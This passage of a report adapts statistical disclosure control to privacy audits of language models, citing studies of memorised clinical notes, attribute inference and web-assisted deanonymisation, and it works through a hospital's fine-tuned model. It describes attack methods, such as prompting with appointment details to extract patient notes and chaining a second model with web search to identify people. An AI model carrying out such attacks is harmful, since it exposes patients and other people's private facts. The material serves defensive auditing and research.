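# Applying statistical disclosure control to audits of language model privacy leakage

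## What agencies protect before a release, and what a language model can reveal

Statistical disclosure control is the set of methods that statistical agencies use to keep published statistics and data from revealing information about identifiable people or firms. Before an agency publishes a table or a file of records, its staff ask whether someone could use it to find a particular person or learn something private about them. Anyone about to release a language model has reason to ask the same question, because the model learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it, and a good deal of that text concerns real people. The agencies have a procedure for answering the question, but they designed it for tables and data files, so an auditor needs to check that each step works for a language model before relying on it.

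### What agencies publish and what they promise

National statistical institutes have traditionally published tables. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), a manual maintained by specialists from several European institutes, distinguishes frequency tables, which count people (how many residents of a region are unemployed), from magnitude tables, which add up an amount (the turnover of all firms in one industry). Agencies also release microdata, files with one record per person, household or firm, because researchers want to run analyses that the published tables don't support. A public use file is available to anyone, so its design alone has to make it safe. A research use file is more detailed and requires a licence. The most detailed data stay in secure facilities, where staff check each result before it leaves.

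Agencies promise respondents that they will keep individual records strictly confidential and use them only for statistics. A United Nations principle and usually national law back this promise, and agencies also have an interest in keeping it because the quality of the answers depends on trust. The European Statistics Code of Practice calls confidentiality "absolutely guaranteed", but working guidance is more modest. In Britain, the Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026) assumes that the risk of disclosure never falls to zero, and tells producers of official statistics to make it acceptably low while keeping the data useful.

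A disclosure happens when someone uses released data to recognise another person or learn something new about them. Agencies treat these as two types of disclosure.

Identity disclosure means someone correctly links a record to a particular person. Suppose a survey file contains no names but gives age, job, town and income, and one record describes a 41-year-old vet in a town with a single veterinary practice. A neighbour who sees the record knows whose it is and learns her income.

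Attribute disclosure means that someone learns a new fact about a particular person, with or without finding that person's record. Suppose a table shows that all six men over 85 in a village have dementia. Anyone who knows one of these men now knows his diagnosis, even though they can't tell which of the six records is his. Domingo-Ferrer (2025) points out in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* that an intruder may also identify someone's record but learn nothing from it because it holds nothing confidential.

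Age, job and town are key variables here, meaning facts that an intruder may already know and can use to find someone. An intruder, whom computer scientists usually call an "attacker", is anyone who identifies people or learns about them from a release. For the Government Analysis Function, intruders include a journalist looking for a story and a colleague who recognises someone by accident.

### The agency's working cycle

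Hundepool and colleagues set out the work as a cycle. For microdata it has six stages:

1. Decide whether the data need protection at all. Rainfall figures do not. Records of people's health or of firms' turnover do.
2. Study the data and their uses: whether the file covers a whole population or a sample, what users want to do with it, and what the agency has already published from the same source.
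3. Assess the risk before any treatment. Staff write a disclosure scenario, a statement of what an intruder might know and what outside information they could match against the file. The scenario gives the list of key variables. Staff then choose a measure of risk and a threshold above which the file needs treatment.
4. Choose a protection method, weighing how much information each candidate would destroy.
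5. Implement it, which means settling on software and parameters, and documenting both.
6. Measure risk and usefulness again, and return to stage 4 or 5 if either is unsatisfactory.

The handbook's opening chapter stops at implementation. *Microdata*, the chapter on files of records, adds a last stage, which compares measurements taken before and after protection. This is arguably the stage a model auditor needs most, because protection can fail unnoticed and only this comparison will show it. The comparison works best when the same measure is used both times. The chapter also recommends that the agency keep its risk figures private but tell users how much information was lost in the treatment.

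The cycle sets the order of the decisions but leaves their content open. According to *Microdata*, statisticians have not agreed on the best way to measure risk, and acceptable levels differ between countries and institutions. An auditor who adopts the cycle must therefore still choose a risk measure and an acceptable level of risk.

Agencies have a few protections for stage 4. They can remove detail while keeping the data true, either by making categories coarser, so that "vet, 41" becomes "professional, 40 to 49", or by replacing a value with a blank or a symbol (suppression). They can also keep the detail but make some of it untrue, either by swapping values between similar records, so that an apparent match may be false, or by adding small random errors (noise).

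Suppressing a risky cell in a table does not protect it if readers can recover its value by subtraction. If a row shows 12, 7 and a blank, and the row total is 20, the blank must be 1. The agency therefore also has to suppress other cells that are harmless in themselves.

### How a language model works

A language model operates on numbers, so software first splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and converts each one into a list of numbers. From the tokens so far, the model calculates the probability of each possible next token. Developers train the model on an enormous collection of text, adjusting its parameters, usually billions of numbers, to make the token that actually came next more probable. They can then fine-tune the model by continuing the training on a smaller, more select collection, such as one hospital's letters. To query the model, a user types a prompt, which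 the model extends one token at a time. The software usually picks among the probable tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

This procedure does not store facts by person. Barberá and Popa-Fabre (2025) explain in *Privacy and Data Protection Risks in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, an expert report for the Council of Europe, that names become associated with personal details because the words occur near each other in the training text. They give the example of a German journalist who had reported on criminal trials for years and whom a chatbot described as the perpetrator of the crimes. The error plainly harmed the journalist, but it fits badly into the agencies' scheme, where a disclosure requires a correct link or a true fact. An audit that counts only disclosures will miss such errors, so it needs a separate count of false statements about real people.

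Barberá and Popa-Fabre also stress the difference between a model and the system a company builds around it. The system may search the web, look up documents in a private archive, or keep a memory of earlier conversations. A model that cannot name anyone by itself may be able to do so with a search engine.

### Three routes by which a model can expose someone

*Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) sorts privacy incidents by the model's role in them. Three of its five categories matter here: the model as a store of data, as an inference engine and as a search engine. The other two cover conversations that leak through the provider's policies or security, and software agents that pass on data they can access. Those are serious problems, but an agency would treat them as matters of physical and computer security, separate from judging a publication.

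*Revealing training text.* A model can reproduce passages it was trained on, particularly those that occurred many times. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest real test for a hospital. The researchers further trained an existing model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of American family practices, then prompted it to write notes about particular patients. When the prompt held only facts such as age, occupation and number of children, on average 4.8% of the generated note matched the patient's real notes word for word. When it held the details on an appointment reminder (name, date of birth, visit date, doctor and practice), 95.9% of the generated notes contained at least one copied passage of 30 tokens or more.

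Domingo-Ferrer argues that releasing a model is fundamentally different from releasing its training data, because an intruder must first mount an attack, and that most published attacks look weaker under real conditions than on paper. The distinction is sound, but the attack in this experiment only required typing the top of a medical note, so for some models the need to mount an attack gives little protection. The experiment's numbers are higher because the notes still contained patients' names and the researchers kept only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis. Much of the copied text was also harmless. Under the appointment prompt, Ronaghi and colleagues classed 36% of the copied tokens as standard template wording.

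A language model can infer private facts that a text does not state, even if the person it describes does not appear in the training data. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used software to strip the identifying details from 222,949 notes from a New York hospital, then trained a small language model to guess what was missing. It recovered the patient's sex more than 99.7% of the time. For the patient's borough, it scored 78.35 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, compared with 82.78 when the notes kept every identifier. The diagnosis alone gave 58.57. Removing the address had removed rather little of the information about where people lived, because illness, insurance and habits vary by neighbourhood.

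Language models can also infer personal information from ordinary conversation. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable? (2026)* surveys research in which models inferred sensitive attributes from users' text and images, and personality traits from their chats with a bot. It notes that such leakage can build up over repeated interactions. Whether these inferences count as disclosure by a particular model depends on how well someone could have guessed the same information without it, so auditors compare results with and without the release, or with and without the person's data.

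Linking an anonymous text to a named person is what agencies call identity disclosure, with the text in place of a record. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of the Hacker News forum who had linked their profiles to LinkedIn. The researchers removed the direct identifiers and gave summaries of the users' posts to a model that could search the web. The model named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and abstained on the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. On partly redacted interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published, the same method appears to have identified 9 of 33 people, although the researchers had to judge those matches by hand.

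Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, avoided that difficulty by generating 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people, so they knew every right answer. Their five best configurations named between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people. With the search engine switched off, three models still named 15% to 28%, using what they had retained from training. Linking and memory are therefore harder to separate in practice than in theory, and testing a model offline does not test for memory alone.

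These rates describe two groups of people who had chosen to identify themselves online, and Lermen and colleagues say the profiles they used are easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. Jiang and colleagues guessed sex, borough, insurance and other attributes from patients' letters, then used those guesses to pick patients out of a complete patient database. Their best success rate was 0.34%, about 37 times the rate from guessing the most common values but far below 47%. However, they used a small model with no web search and did not try to use the distinctive details of a letter, so the result is better treated as a lower bound.

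Research has not covered these risks evenly. Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 papers on privacy in AI from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt with either the memorisation of training data or the cryptographic protection of conversations. Agencies, by contrast, have worked mostly on the risks of linking and of inference from what is already published, which is a fair reason to look at their methods.

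### The hospital group's model

The numbers from here on come from an invented case. A hospital group serves a region of one million people. It has fine-tuned an existing language model on de-identified letters about 20,000 of its patients, and must decide whether and how to release the model. It could let anyone download the model's parameters, which it could never undo. It could keep the model on its own servers and answer queries. Or it could admit approved researchers to a trusted research environment, a secure facility where staff check everything that is taken out.

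The letters cover 20,000 of the region's million people, or 2%. A patient whose combination of age, job and town is unique among the 20,000 is a sample unique, but several people outside the file may share that combination. Only a population unique, the sole person among the million with those traits, is certain to be the right match. Agencies rely heavily on this distinction when they calculate risk. The chance that others share a combination protects the hospital's patients less than it would protect people in a survey, because a letter mentions far more than three facts.

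In the United States, "de-identified" commonly means that software has removed the 18 categories of identifier listed in a federal privacy rule, such as names, dates and record numbers. Agencies would call this mostly suppression. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, measured how well it works on 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Houston. Under standard instructions, the best system they tried caught 96.0% of the identifiers and missed 211, or about two a note. Of those missed, 61 were local identifiers, such as the hospital's abbreviation or the name of a building, and 48 of these were recovered when the model was told to look for local identifiers.

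The reference annotations were also incomplete. The models removed 414 items that the human annotators had not marked, and an expert who checked 49 of these found that all were genuine identifiers. A hospital that scores its de-identification system against its own annotations may therefore fail to count identifiers that both the system and the annotators missed.

The routes can also combine. Suppose the hospital's fine-tuned model, given a suitable prompt, reproduces most of a letter about a woman with a rare muscle disease who runs a riding school. The letter contains no name. An intruder pastes it into a second model with web access, which finds a local newspaper article about the riding school and identifies her. An audit that tests the released model by itself would miss this, because the identification happens in the second model, which never saw the hospital's data.

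### Where the agencies' concepts fit

The table pairs the agencies' main concepts with their counterparts in an audit of the hospital's model.

| Agency concept | What it is for an agency | Counterpart in the hospital's audit | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | One row per person, with the same columns for everyone | All the letters about one patient; after training, their traces across the parameters | Poor: no row exists to inspect, alter or delete |
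| Key variables | A short list fixed in advance, such as age, job and town | Any detail in a letter or prompt, including a hobby or a turn of phrase | Partial: the idea holds, but nobody can write out the full list |
| Release | A fixed table or file, published on a known date | Downloadable parameters, or a service that answers queries | Partial: the parameters are fixed, while a service can change and gain tools |
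| Intruder | Someone matching the file against personal knowledge or a register | Someone prompting the model, perhaps with a second model and a search engine | Good, once the tools are in the scenario |
| Published output | Cells or values that staff can read before publication | Answers that do not exist until somebody asks for them | Poor: staff can only sample them |

An agency's checker can look at a table and see a cell with one person in it. A trained model is much harder to check. *Disclosure Control of Machine Learning Models from Trusted Research Environments (TRE)* (Jefferson, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues, 2021) describes the file a checker receives when a researcher asks to take a model out of a secure facility. It holds the model's architecture, parameters and some settings, in a form that people mostly cannot read and could not interpret if they did. Seeing nothing wrong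 in such a file is therefore little evidence that it is safe to release. Jefferson and colleagues interviewed staff at 14 British and 6 foreign facilities and found no mature procedure for such requests at any of them. The facilities follow a scheme known as the Five Safes, and the researchers feared that models would undermine one of the five, "safe outputs".

Since auditors can't find leaks by reading, they have to probe the model. One of the most common probes from computer science is membership inference, which means working out whether a person's data was used to train a model. How much a successful inference reveals depends on who is in the training set. Membership shows only that someone was a patient if the hospital drew its letters from every department, but it reveals the diagnosis if all the letters came from an HIV clinic, even if no letter states it. Domingo-Ferrer makes the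 same point about any training set whose members share a condition.

Computer science also offers differential privacy, which doesn't require anyone to read outputs. It mathematically limits how much one person's data can change what a release shows. A number called epsilon sets the limit, and smaller values give more protection. Domingo-Ferrer objects that differential privacy at meaningful settings can cut a model's accuracy by ten percentage points or more. A more immediate problem for the hospital is that differential privacy is usually applied to a language model during training. The hospital has already trained its model, so it would have to start the fine-tuning again.

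## Separating leakage about a person from prediction by general patterns

When an auditor asks the hospital's model about patients, only some of the correct answers will come from the patients' own letters. The model may give scarred lungs as the likely diagnosis for a retired shipyard worker because his letter was in the training data, or because many shipyard workers breathed in asbestos. The output looks the same in both cases. Statisticians disagreed about whether both are disclosures long before anyone audited language models, and the auditor has to decide this first because it determines what to measure.

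### Dalenius's definition, and why no useful release can meet it

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a release discloses something about a person if it lets someone determine a value, such as her income or diagnosis, more accurately than they could without it. In *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork sees it as a merit of this definition that the publisher is responsible only for what the release adds, so a hospital would not be responsible for revealing a diagnosis that the patient had already posted online.

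Any useful release changes what people believe about each other. Dwork (2011) gives the example of a study finding that smoking causes cancer. Mary smokes, and her insurance premiums rise. By Dalenius's definition, the study has disclosed something about Mary, since her insurer can now estimate her risk more accurately. But her premiums rise whether or not she took part in the study. The researchers could have prevented this only by withholding the finding from everyone, including smokers who might have quit because of it. According to *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* (2024), blocking all inferences of this kind would prevent most scientific work.

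*On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) proves that the definition fails even if it tolerates small gains in accuracy. For any useful release, there is some piece of side information that is worthless by itself but exposes a secret when combined with the release. Suppose that exact height is sensitive, and an intruder knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. Once someone publishes average heights by nationality, the intruder can work out her height, even if she is not in the data.

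The general proof gives the intruder a note that can be decoded only after the release. Suppose the secret is whether a patient has a condition, and the release will reveal something nobody can predict, such as whether the number of asthma patients is odd or even. The note reads "match" if the patient has the condition and the number is odd, or if she doesn't and it is even. Otherwise it reads "no match". Because odd and even are equally likely, the note is useless until the release reveals which is correct, and the intruder can then work out the diagnosis. Dwork and Naor extend the argument to longer secrets and to releases with deliberate errors, and it covers services that answer questions as well as published files.

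They call their intruder "arguably contrived", which is fair, since whoever wrote the note must already have known the diagnosis. The theorem shows that no promise can hold against every possible intruder, but it doesn't show how often releases do harm in practice. For an auditor, Mary's case is the more serious objection because it doesn't depend on a contrived intruder.

### The comparison with and without a person's data

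Following Dwork, the auditor instead compares what an intruder could infer from a release made with the person's data and what the same intruder could infer from a release made without it. Mary's premiums rise in both cases, so her data did not cause the rise. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which deals with the 2020 US census, states explicitly that an unwanted inference is a breach only if including the person's information caused it. Differential privacy is based on the same comparison.

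Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023), in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, checked the with-and-without comparison, Dalenius's before-and-after comparison and absolute risk against a list of requirements. Absolute risk is a cruder measure that considers only how sure an intruder is after the release. None met every requirement, but the with-and-without comparison met the most and absolute risk the fewest. Absolute risk can be high even when a release discloses nothing. For example, someone who is 98% sure that a construction worker is a man will still be 98% sure after reading an empty release.

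The exercise was not quite neutral, though. Twelve of the fourteen authors had Census Bureau affiliations, and the Bureau was under criticism for using differential privacy in the 2020 census. One of their requirements is that general inferences should not count as breaches, which already rules out Dalenius's definition of disclosure.

Better evidence for the comparison comes from what happens when researchers omit it. Census Bureau staff rebuilt individual records from the published tables of the 2010 census. Abowd and Hawes (2022) report in *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* that 91.8% of the rebuilt records matched the confidential file on location, sex, age, race and ethnicity. The Bureau also argued that an intruder could use such records to infer people's race and ethnicity.

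An attacker can often infer a person's race without using that person's own answers. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022) gives the example of Bob, who lives in Montana, where 89.4% of respondents reported their race as white alone. Anyone who guesses from that figure that Bob is white will probably be right. Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, recount that assigning everyone the majority race and ethnicity of their census block gave better results than the Census Bureau's re-identification attack. When the Bureau's researchers later excluded people who belonged to their block's majority, they could still predict race and ethnicity with 95% precision for 0.3% of the population. This correction made the problem much smaller, but 0.3% is still close to a million people.

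An attack on a machine learning model that sets doses of the blood thinner warfarin beat a guess based on overall frequencies by 22%, and the researchers concluded that the model was leaking patients' data. Francis and Wagner point out that the same researchers had also run the attack on people outside the training data. The attack did 3% better on patients in the training data than on those people.

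The comparison is weaker where groups are small. A census block had 29 residents on average in 2010, and the majority in so small a group may not be a general pattern. The table of six men over 85, all with dementia, is a harder case. If one man's record is removed, the table still shows dementia in all five of the others, and an intruder would make nearly the same guess about him. Applied strictly to one man at a time, the test therefore finds little wrong with a table that any agency would refuse to publish. Jarmin and colleagues treat an almost identical case, in which all ten men of a certain age and ethnicity in a postcode have cancer, as a breach.

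*Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) warns that some secrets appear in many people's data at once, such as a genome, which contains information about close relatives. Hospital letters raise the same difficulty because they routinely record family history. If a daughter's letter mentions that her mother has Huntington's disease, a model trained without the mother's own letters may still reveal the mother's diagnosis. For the test to be valid, the auditor has to remove everything about the mother from all the letters, including what her daughter told the doctor.

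### The No Inference criterion

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, included the comparison in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, adopted on 7 July 2026. The EDPB took comments until 30 October and had not published a final version by early December, so the details may change.

The guidelines help a publisher decide whether data is anonymous, in which case the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to it. Under their three criteria, no combination of values should isolate one person's record, nobody should be able to link a record to other data about the same person, and nobody should be able to draw a "specific and meaningful" inference. Data that meets all three criteria is safely anonymous. If it fails one, further analysis is needed to decide whether it is still anonymous.

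An inference is specific if it concerns a single person who is identified or could be. It is also meaningful if it is liable to affect that person's rights and interests, relies on the released data, and could not have been made from general knowledge or data about the population at large. The EDPB gives the example of a bank that learns from anonymised loan records that people with certain traits tend not to repay, then applies this finding to an applicant who was never in the records. The applicant may lose the loan, but the inference is not meaningful in this sense because it generalises from other people, so the loan records can still count as anonymous.

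The bank's conclusion about the applicant is still personal data. In effect, the draft makes the publisher responsible only for inferences that depend on someone's own record, and leaves general inferences to the rules on how people use them.

The draft gives a publisher three ways to establish whether an inference does depend on it:

1. Ideally, the publisher traces how someone would reach the conclusion.
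2. If the process is too opaque for that, the publisher produces the release twice, once from the full original data and once with everything relating to the person taken out. An inference that works only with the first version relies on the person's data. One that works equally well with both comes from the population.
3. If the publisher can do neither, for example because it has deleted the original data, it can show that general knowledge or population data would have supported the same inference. This creates a presumption in its favour (a "rebuttal presumption" in the draft, apparently meaning one that evidence can overturn).

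The criterion applies to AI models even though they hold correlations instead of records. The EDPB states that someone can prompt a model with additional information to elicit something new about a particular individual, and that the model violates the criterion if the inference is also meaningful.

### One patient at 10%, 30% and 60%

Suppose an intruder wonders whether one of the hospital's patients has epilepsy. The intruder knows her age and job and that she recently gave up driving. Using every available source except the hospital's model, including public chatbots, the intruder puts the chance at 10%. A model fine-tuned on all the letters except hers would raise that estimate to 30%, because other patients' letters link giving up driving at her age with epilepsy. The hospital's actual model raises it to 60%.

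Her neighbour has the same traits but has never been a patient. The neighbour's figure rises from 10% to 30% and stays there.

| Standard | What it looks at | Patient | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute risk | The intruder's belief after the release | 60% | 30% |
| Dalenius | Belief before and after the release | 50 points | 20 points |
| With and without | Belief from a release made without her data, and from one made with it | 30 points | 0 |
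| No Inference criterion (draft) | The same difference, if the inference is specific and meaningful | 30 points, if that is enough to matter | 0 |

Dalenius's 50 points depend heavily on how little the intruder knew beforehand. Dwork imagines an intruder who believes that everyone has two left feet and would therefore learn something about every living person from even the most ordinary statistics. The 30 points also depend on prior knowledge, though less. An intruder who had watched the patient have a seizure would already be almost certain, so the letter could add little.

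The qualification in the last row reflects a gap in the draft. Its nearly yes-or-no test separates inferences that work only with the person's data from those that work just as well without it, and a rise from 30% to 60% fits neither category. A footnote on the third method suggests looking for a significantly different belief "on which an action could turn". This is sensible because an employer who would ignore a 30% suspicion might act on a 60% one, but the EDPB gives no figure, so the hospital would have to choose and defend one.

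Averages can't settle the question either, because under the EDPB's draft a technique can succeed even if it works against only one person. But the intruder must know which guess to trust. If a technique gets one employee's salary right and nobody can tell whose, the EDPB does not count it as a success.

The 30% figure takes the most computation to get. An agency can delete a row and rerun its table in seconds, but the hospital would have to repeat the fine-tuning without the patient's letters, and do so 20,000 times to cover everyone. With less computation, it could fine-tune once more with a random group of patients left out, then compare the guesses about them with the guesses about patients whose letters stayed in. This gives an average difference for the group, which may hide a large difference for one patient with an unusual letter, so the hospital would still want to retrain separately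 for a few patients it has reason to worry about.

The original model, which the hospital already has, is a poor substitute for one fine-tuned without her letter, because it wasn't trained on the other 19,999 patients' letters either. It might put the chance of epilepsy at only 15%, and the hospital would then attribute 45 points to her letter when it contributed 30. The warfarin researchers made much the same mistake. Francis and Wagner instead recommend comparing against the best prediction that any method can make from the raw data about everyone else. That guards against false alarms, but if such a method reached 50%, her letter would appear to add only 10 points, even though the hospital's own model would have given 30% without it. The hospital should probably report the like-for-like comparison first and the one with the stronger baseline beside it.

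Removing the patient's letters can only show whether the model learned her diagnosis from them. The original model's training text may include a newspaper interview in which she talked about her epilepsy, and Wen and Li's tests without web search suggest that models do retain facts about real people. If the original model had already learned her diagnosis, both versions will reveal it and the test will show no difference. That result would rule out the hospital's letters as the source, but it would not show that the model inferred her diagnosis from general patterns.

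### When a correct guess owes nothing to the person's data

Suppose the neighbour writes on a forum about giving up driving and sometimes losing a few minutes. An acquaintance pastes the posts into the hospital's model and asks what might be wrong. The model correctly gives epilepsy as the most likely explanation. The training data contained nothing about the neighbour, so there is nothing to remove and the with-and-without test gives a score of zero.

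The result would be different if the posts were the release under examination, because the guess depends on them and they therefore reveal something about her. The EDPB gives a comparable example of an app whose location tracks carry no names but show where each user sleeps and works. It treats the resulting home and work addresses as specific and meaningful inferences. A hospital publishing de-identified letters would likewise have to count what a capable model could infer from them, but this hospital wants to publish a model, so the same inference about the same kind of text is not counted. An audit has to make clear whether it is judging the release of the text or of the model.

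Some consider the neighbour's case ordinary statistical learning rather than a leak. Jarmin and colleagues accept that general inferences can be harmful but would not attribute the harm to the system that protects the data. The hospital kept its promise to its patients and made no promise to the neighbour. It could not help her by deleting data unless it removed what the model has learned about epilepsy, and a neurologist reading the same posts might reach the same conclusion. Even on this view, she has cause for complaint. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* concedes that a person protected by differential privacy might still strongly prefer that nobody had run the analysis.

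Others think privacy should be judged by harm. *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy* (2010) describes an attack that learns a pattern from data released under differential privacy and uses it to predict private facts about individuals. The pattern hardly changes if any one person withdraws or lies, so the guarantee holds, but the predictions are still quite accurate as long as most contributors told the truth. Differential privacy is meant to make people nearly indifferent to whether they take part, and the paper objects that an attacker who is confident of the answer is also indifferent to whether they do. *Inferential or Differential* (2012) uses the term "inferential privacy" for a limit on what other people's records reveal about a target, which differential privacy does not provide.

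The first position seems right about responsibility for the training data, and an audit that ignored it would fail every useful medical model. But it was developed for published statistics, where a reader had to notice a pattern and then apply it to someone. The hospital's model automates both steps for anyone who can paste in some text. The rise from 30% to 60% can affect at most the 20,000 people who have letters in the training data. The rise from 10% to 30% can affect any of the region's million residents with the relevant traits, and 980,000 of those residents never had a letter in the data.

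The hospital is responsible for only part of that exposure. If a public chatbot would make the same guess from the same posts, withholding the hospital's model protects nobody, so the 10% starting figure has to include what public chatbots can guess. As they improve, that figure will rise and the hospital's share will shrink, even though the neighbour will be no better off.

The two parts also need different remedies. Repeating the fine-tuning without the patient's letters, or with differential privacy, would reduce the second rise, from 30% to 60%, but leave the first roughly unchanged. To reduce the first, the hospital would have to restrict who can use the model or block its predictions about particular people's health.

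The audit should therefore report both the with-and-without difference and the general rise, never only their total. Suppose a model took the patient from 10% to 55% without her letter and to 60% with it. The total would still be 50 points, but deleting her letter would lower her figure by only 5. If the audit reported only the with-and-without difference, this model would look six times safer than the hospital's, even though it would also take her neighbour from 10% to 55%. The hospital should state how many patients the with-and-without difference affects. For the general rise, it should describe the people outside the training data about whom the model can make such guesses, and what an intruder would need to know about them first.

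## Describing the intruder: motives, knowledge, tools and access

The 10%, 30% and 60% in the epilepsy example all apply to one intruder, who knew the patient's age and job and that she had recently given up driving. Someone who knew only her age would get different figures from the same model. Agencies therefore write the disclosure scenario before they calculate any risk.

### From motive to key variables

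In 1991 Marsh and colleagues argued for releasing samples of anonymised records from the British census. They split the risk into two parts:

pr(identification) = pr(identification | attempt) × pr(attempt)

pr(attempt) is the chance that anyone tries to identify a person, and pr(identification | attempt) is the chance that they succeed if they try. Marsh and colleagues calculated the chance of success, found it negligible, and assumed that few people would attempt identification when it was so likely to fail.

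Marsh and colleagues pictured the owner of a large database trying to add census details to it. Mark Elliot and Angela Dale objected, in Statistics Netherlands' *Statistical disclosure control* (1999), that an intruder's chance of success depends on the method, which depends on what the intruder wants. A journalist who wants to discredit the census needs only one match and can look for the most distinctive person in the file, so a file that is fairly safe from the database owner can still be unsafe from the journalist. The journalist may even get a story from an unverified match.

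Elliot and Dale proposed describing each attack under eleven headings. The UK Anonymisation Network (UKAN) later rearranged them into inputs and outputs. In UKAN's *Building disclosure scenarios* (2020), the analyst starts with these inputs:

- the intruder's motivation
- their means, which covers skills, equipment and other data
- their opportunity to get at the release
- the target variables, meaning the facts they hope to learn
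- whether they could reach the same goal more easily some other way
- how far errors in the data would hinder them

The analyst uses the intruder's motives, knowledge, tools and access to identify the type of attack and the key variables. The analyst then judges how likely an attempt is, how likely it is to succeed and what the consequences would be.

Before this scheme, researchers had mostly chosen key variables by convenience. Elliot and Dale found one study that used four besides geography and another that used up to 68. A scenario gives a reason for the choice, because a fact is a key variable only if the scenario's intruder knows it and can find it in the release. This makes hospital letters more manageable, because an auditor can list what a particular intruder is likely to know.

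Motive is the most disputed heading. Nobody can reliably estimate pr(attempt), so agencies have tended to set it to 1 (Elliot, Mackey and Purdam, 2011, *Formalizing the Selection of Key Variables in Disclosure Risk Scenarios*). The EDPB also warns against counting "lack of motivation" as protection. Motives are hard to prove and can change, and people sometimes identify others by accident. The EDPB does let a publisher weigh what the intruder would gain against the cost and the risk of being caught. It would be sensible for the hospital to use motive to decide which attacks to describe, and then assume that someone will try them.

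### Neighbours, registers and accidents

Agencies reuse a few standard scenarios. In the nosy neighbour scenario, described in *Microdata*, the intruder knows a good deal about one or two people and looks for them in the file. In a matching scenario, the intruder has a register of named people and searches the whole file for records that match it on the key variables.

Agencies usually make the matching intruder stronger than a real one. They assume that the intruder's register covers the entire population and agrees perfectly with the file on every true match. Real data contain mistakes and go out of date, and UKAN cites an estimate that such mismatches cut the number of correct unique matches in one study by as much as two thirds. UKAN advises treating this reduction as a margin of error to keep in reserve, because the two sources may agree exactly for any particular person.

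Spontaneous recognition can happen without an intruder who sets out to identify someone. UKAN gives the example of a 16-year-old widower with a baby. A neighbour who comes across a matching record in a file about the area will assume it is his. The 2011 census recorded seven 16-year-old widowers in the UK, so the neighbour could be wrong, but the child and the location make a correct match quite likely. This seldom happens with a large file, because someone who knows the person has to be looking at that particular record. The same could happen with a language model if a doctor asked for a sample letter and received most of a real one about an acquaintance.

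An intruder's chances also depend on response knowledge, which means knowing that the target is in the data. An intruder who picks one of the region's residents at random has a 2% chance of picking someone in the hospital's training data. Suppose the hospital group has 100,000 patients in all. If the intruder knows that the target is one of them, the chance that she is in the training data rises to 20%. If she has mentioned that her letters were used in the project, it is close to 100%.

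### Surveying what outsiders could know

The weakest part of a scenario has usually been its account of what the intruder knows from other sources. Elliot and colleagues describe this account as largely "informed guesswork", and developed data environment analysis to replace the guesses with a survey of what information exists. Researchers collect the forms that banks, shops and clubs ask people to fill in, because an organisation that asks for a full date of birth probably stores it. They also search public registers, interview companies that sell personal data, and give an independent person a fixed time to find out as much as possible about a topic. In addition, they study what workmates and neighbours ordinarily know about each other.

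Elliot and colleagues then score how hard each public source is to use. They add points for how people access it (1 to 4), whether they can get the whole database or only search for individuals (1 to 3), and price (1 to 3). A free online register scores 4 if anyone can download all of it, which counts as low effort. If it returns only one name per search, it scores 6, which is in the middle band. The two extra points reflect the effort of searching by hand, which an intruder can avoid with software that runs thousands of searches overnight.

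They also saw a good case for letting statistical agencies ignore what people publish about themselves, since people volunteer it and it is scattered across many sites. The scattering gave some protection in 2011 but gives much less now. Lermen and colleagues identified Hacker News users largely through this kind of material, so an auditor should include it in what the intruder is assumed to know.

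### The motivated intruder

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives organisations a ready-made description of an intruder. Its current guidance dates from March 2025. According to the ICO's *About this guidance* (2025), the guidance covers free text as well as tables and is not a statutory code, but the ICO will take it into account when it investigates.

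The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* describes a "motivated intruder" who is reasonably competent and wants to identify someone. This person can use the internet, libraries and public documents, and will question people who know the target or advertise for such people to come forward. The ICO's list of obvious sources includes the electoral roll, local newspapers, social media and generative AI chatbots.

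The ICO's standard excludes less than its modest-sounding intruder suggests. It leaves out purely hypothetical means, and it does not count an educated guess as a disclosure, even a correct one, unless there is some certainty that the information is about that person. It also considers doctors and financial advisers unlikely intruders where they have a professional duty of confidentiality, though it asks organisations to think about who might break the rules for money. It does not rule out specialist skills or crime. Organisations should consider intruders with stronger tools where data are valuable, as with confidential files, which surely include hospital letters.

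The ICO consulted on draft guidance for research data from August to October 2026. *ICO consults on draft guidance on anonymisation and pseudonymisation for research* (Leiu, 2026) reports that text such as clinical notes may still identify someone after the direct identifiers are removed, and that a trusted research environment does not make the data inside it anonymous. The draft also warns against relying only on machine learning tools to strip identifiers, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO launches consultation on draft guidance regarding anonymisation and pseudonymisation* (2026). These points weigh against assuming that an intruder would get nothing useful from the hospital's letters because software has cleaned them.

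### Means reasonably likely to be used

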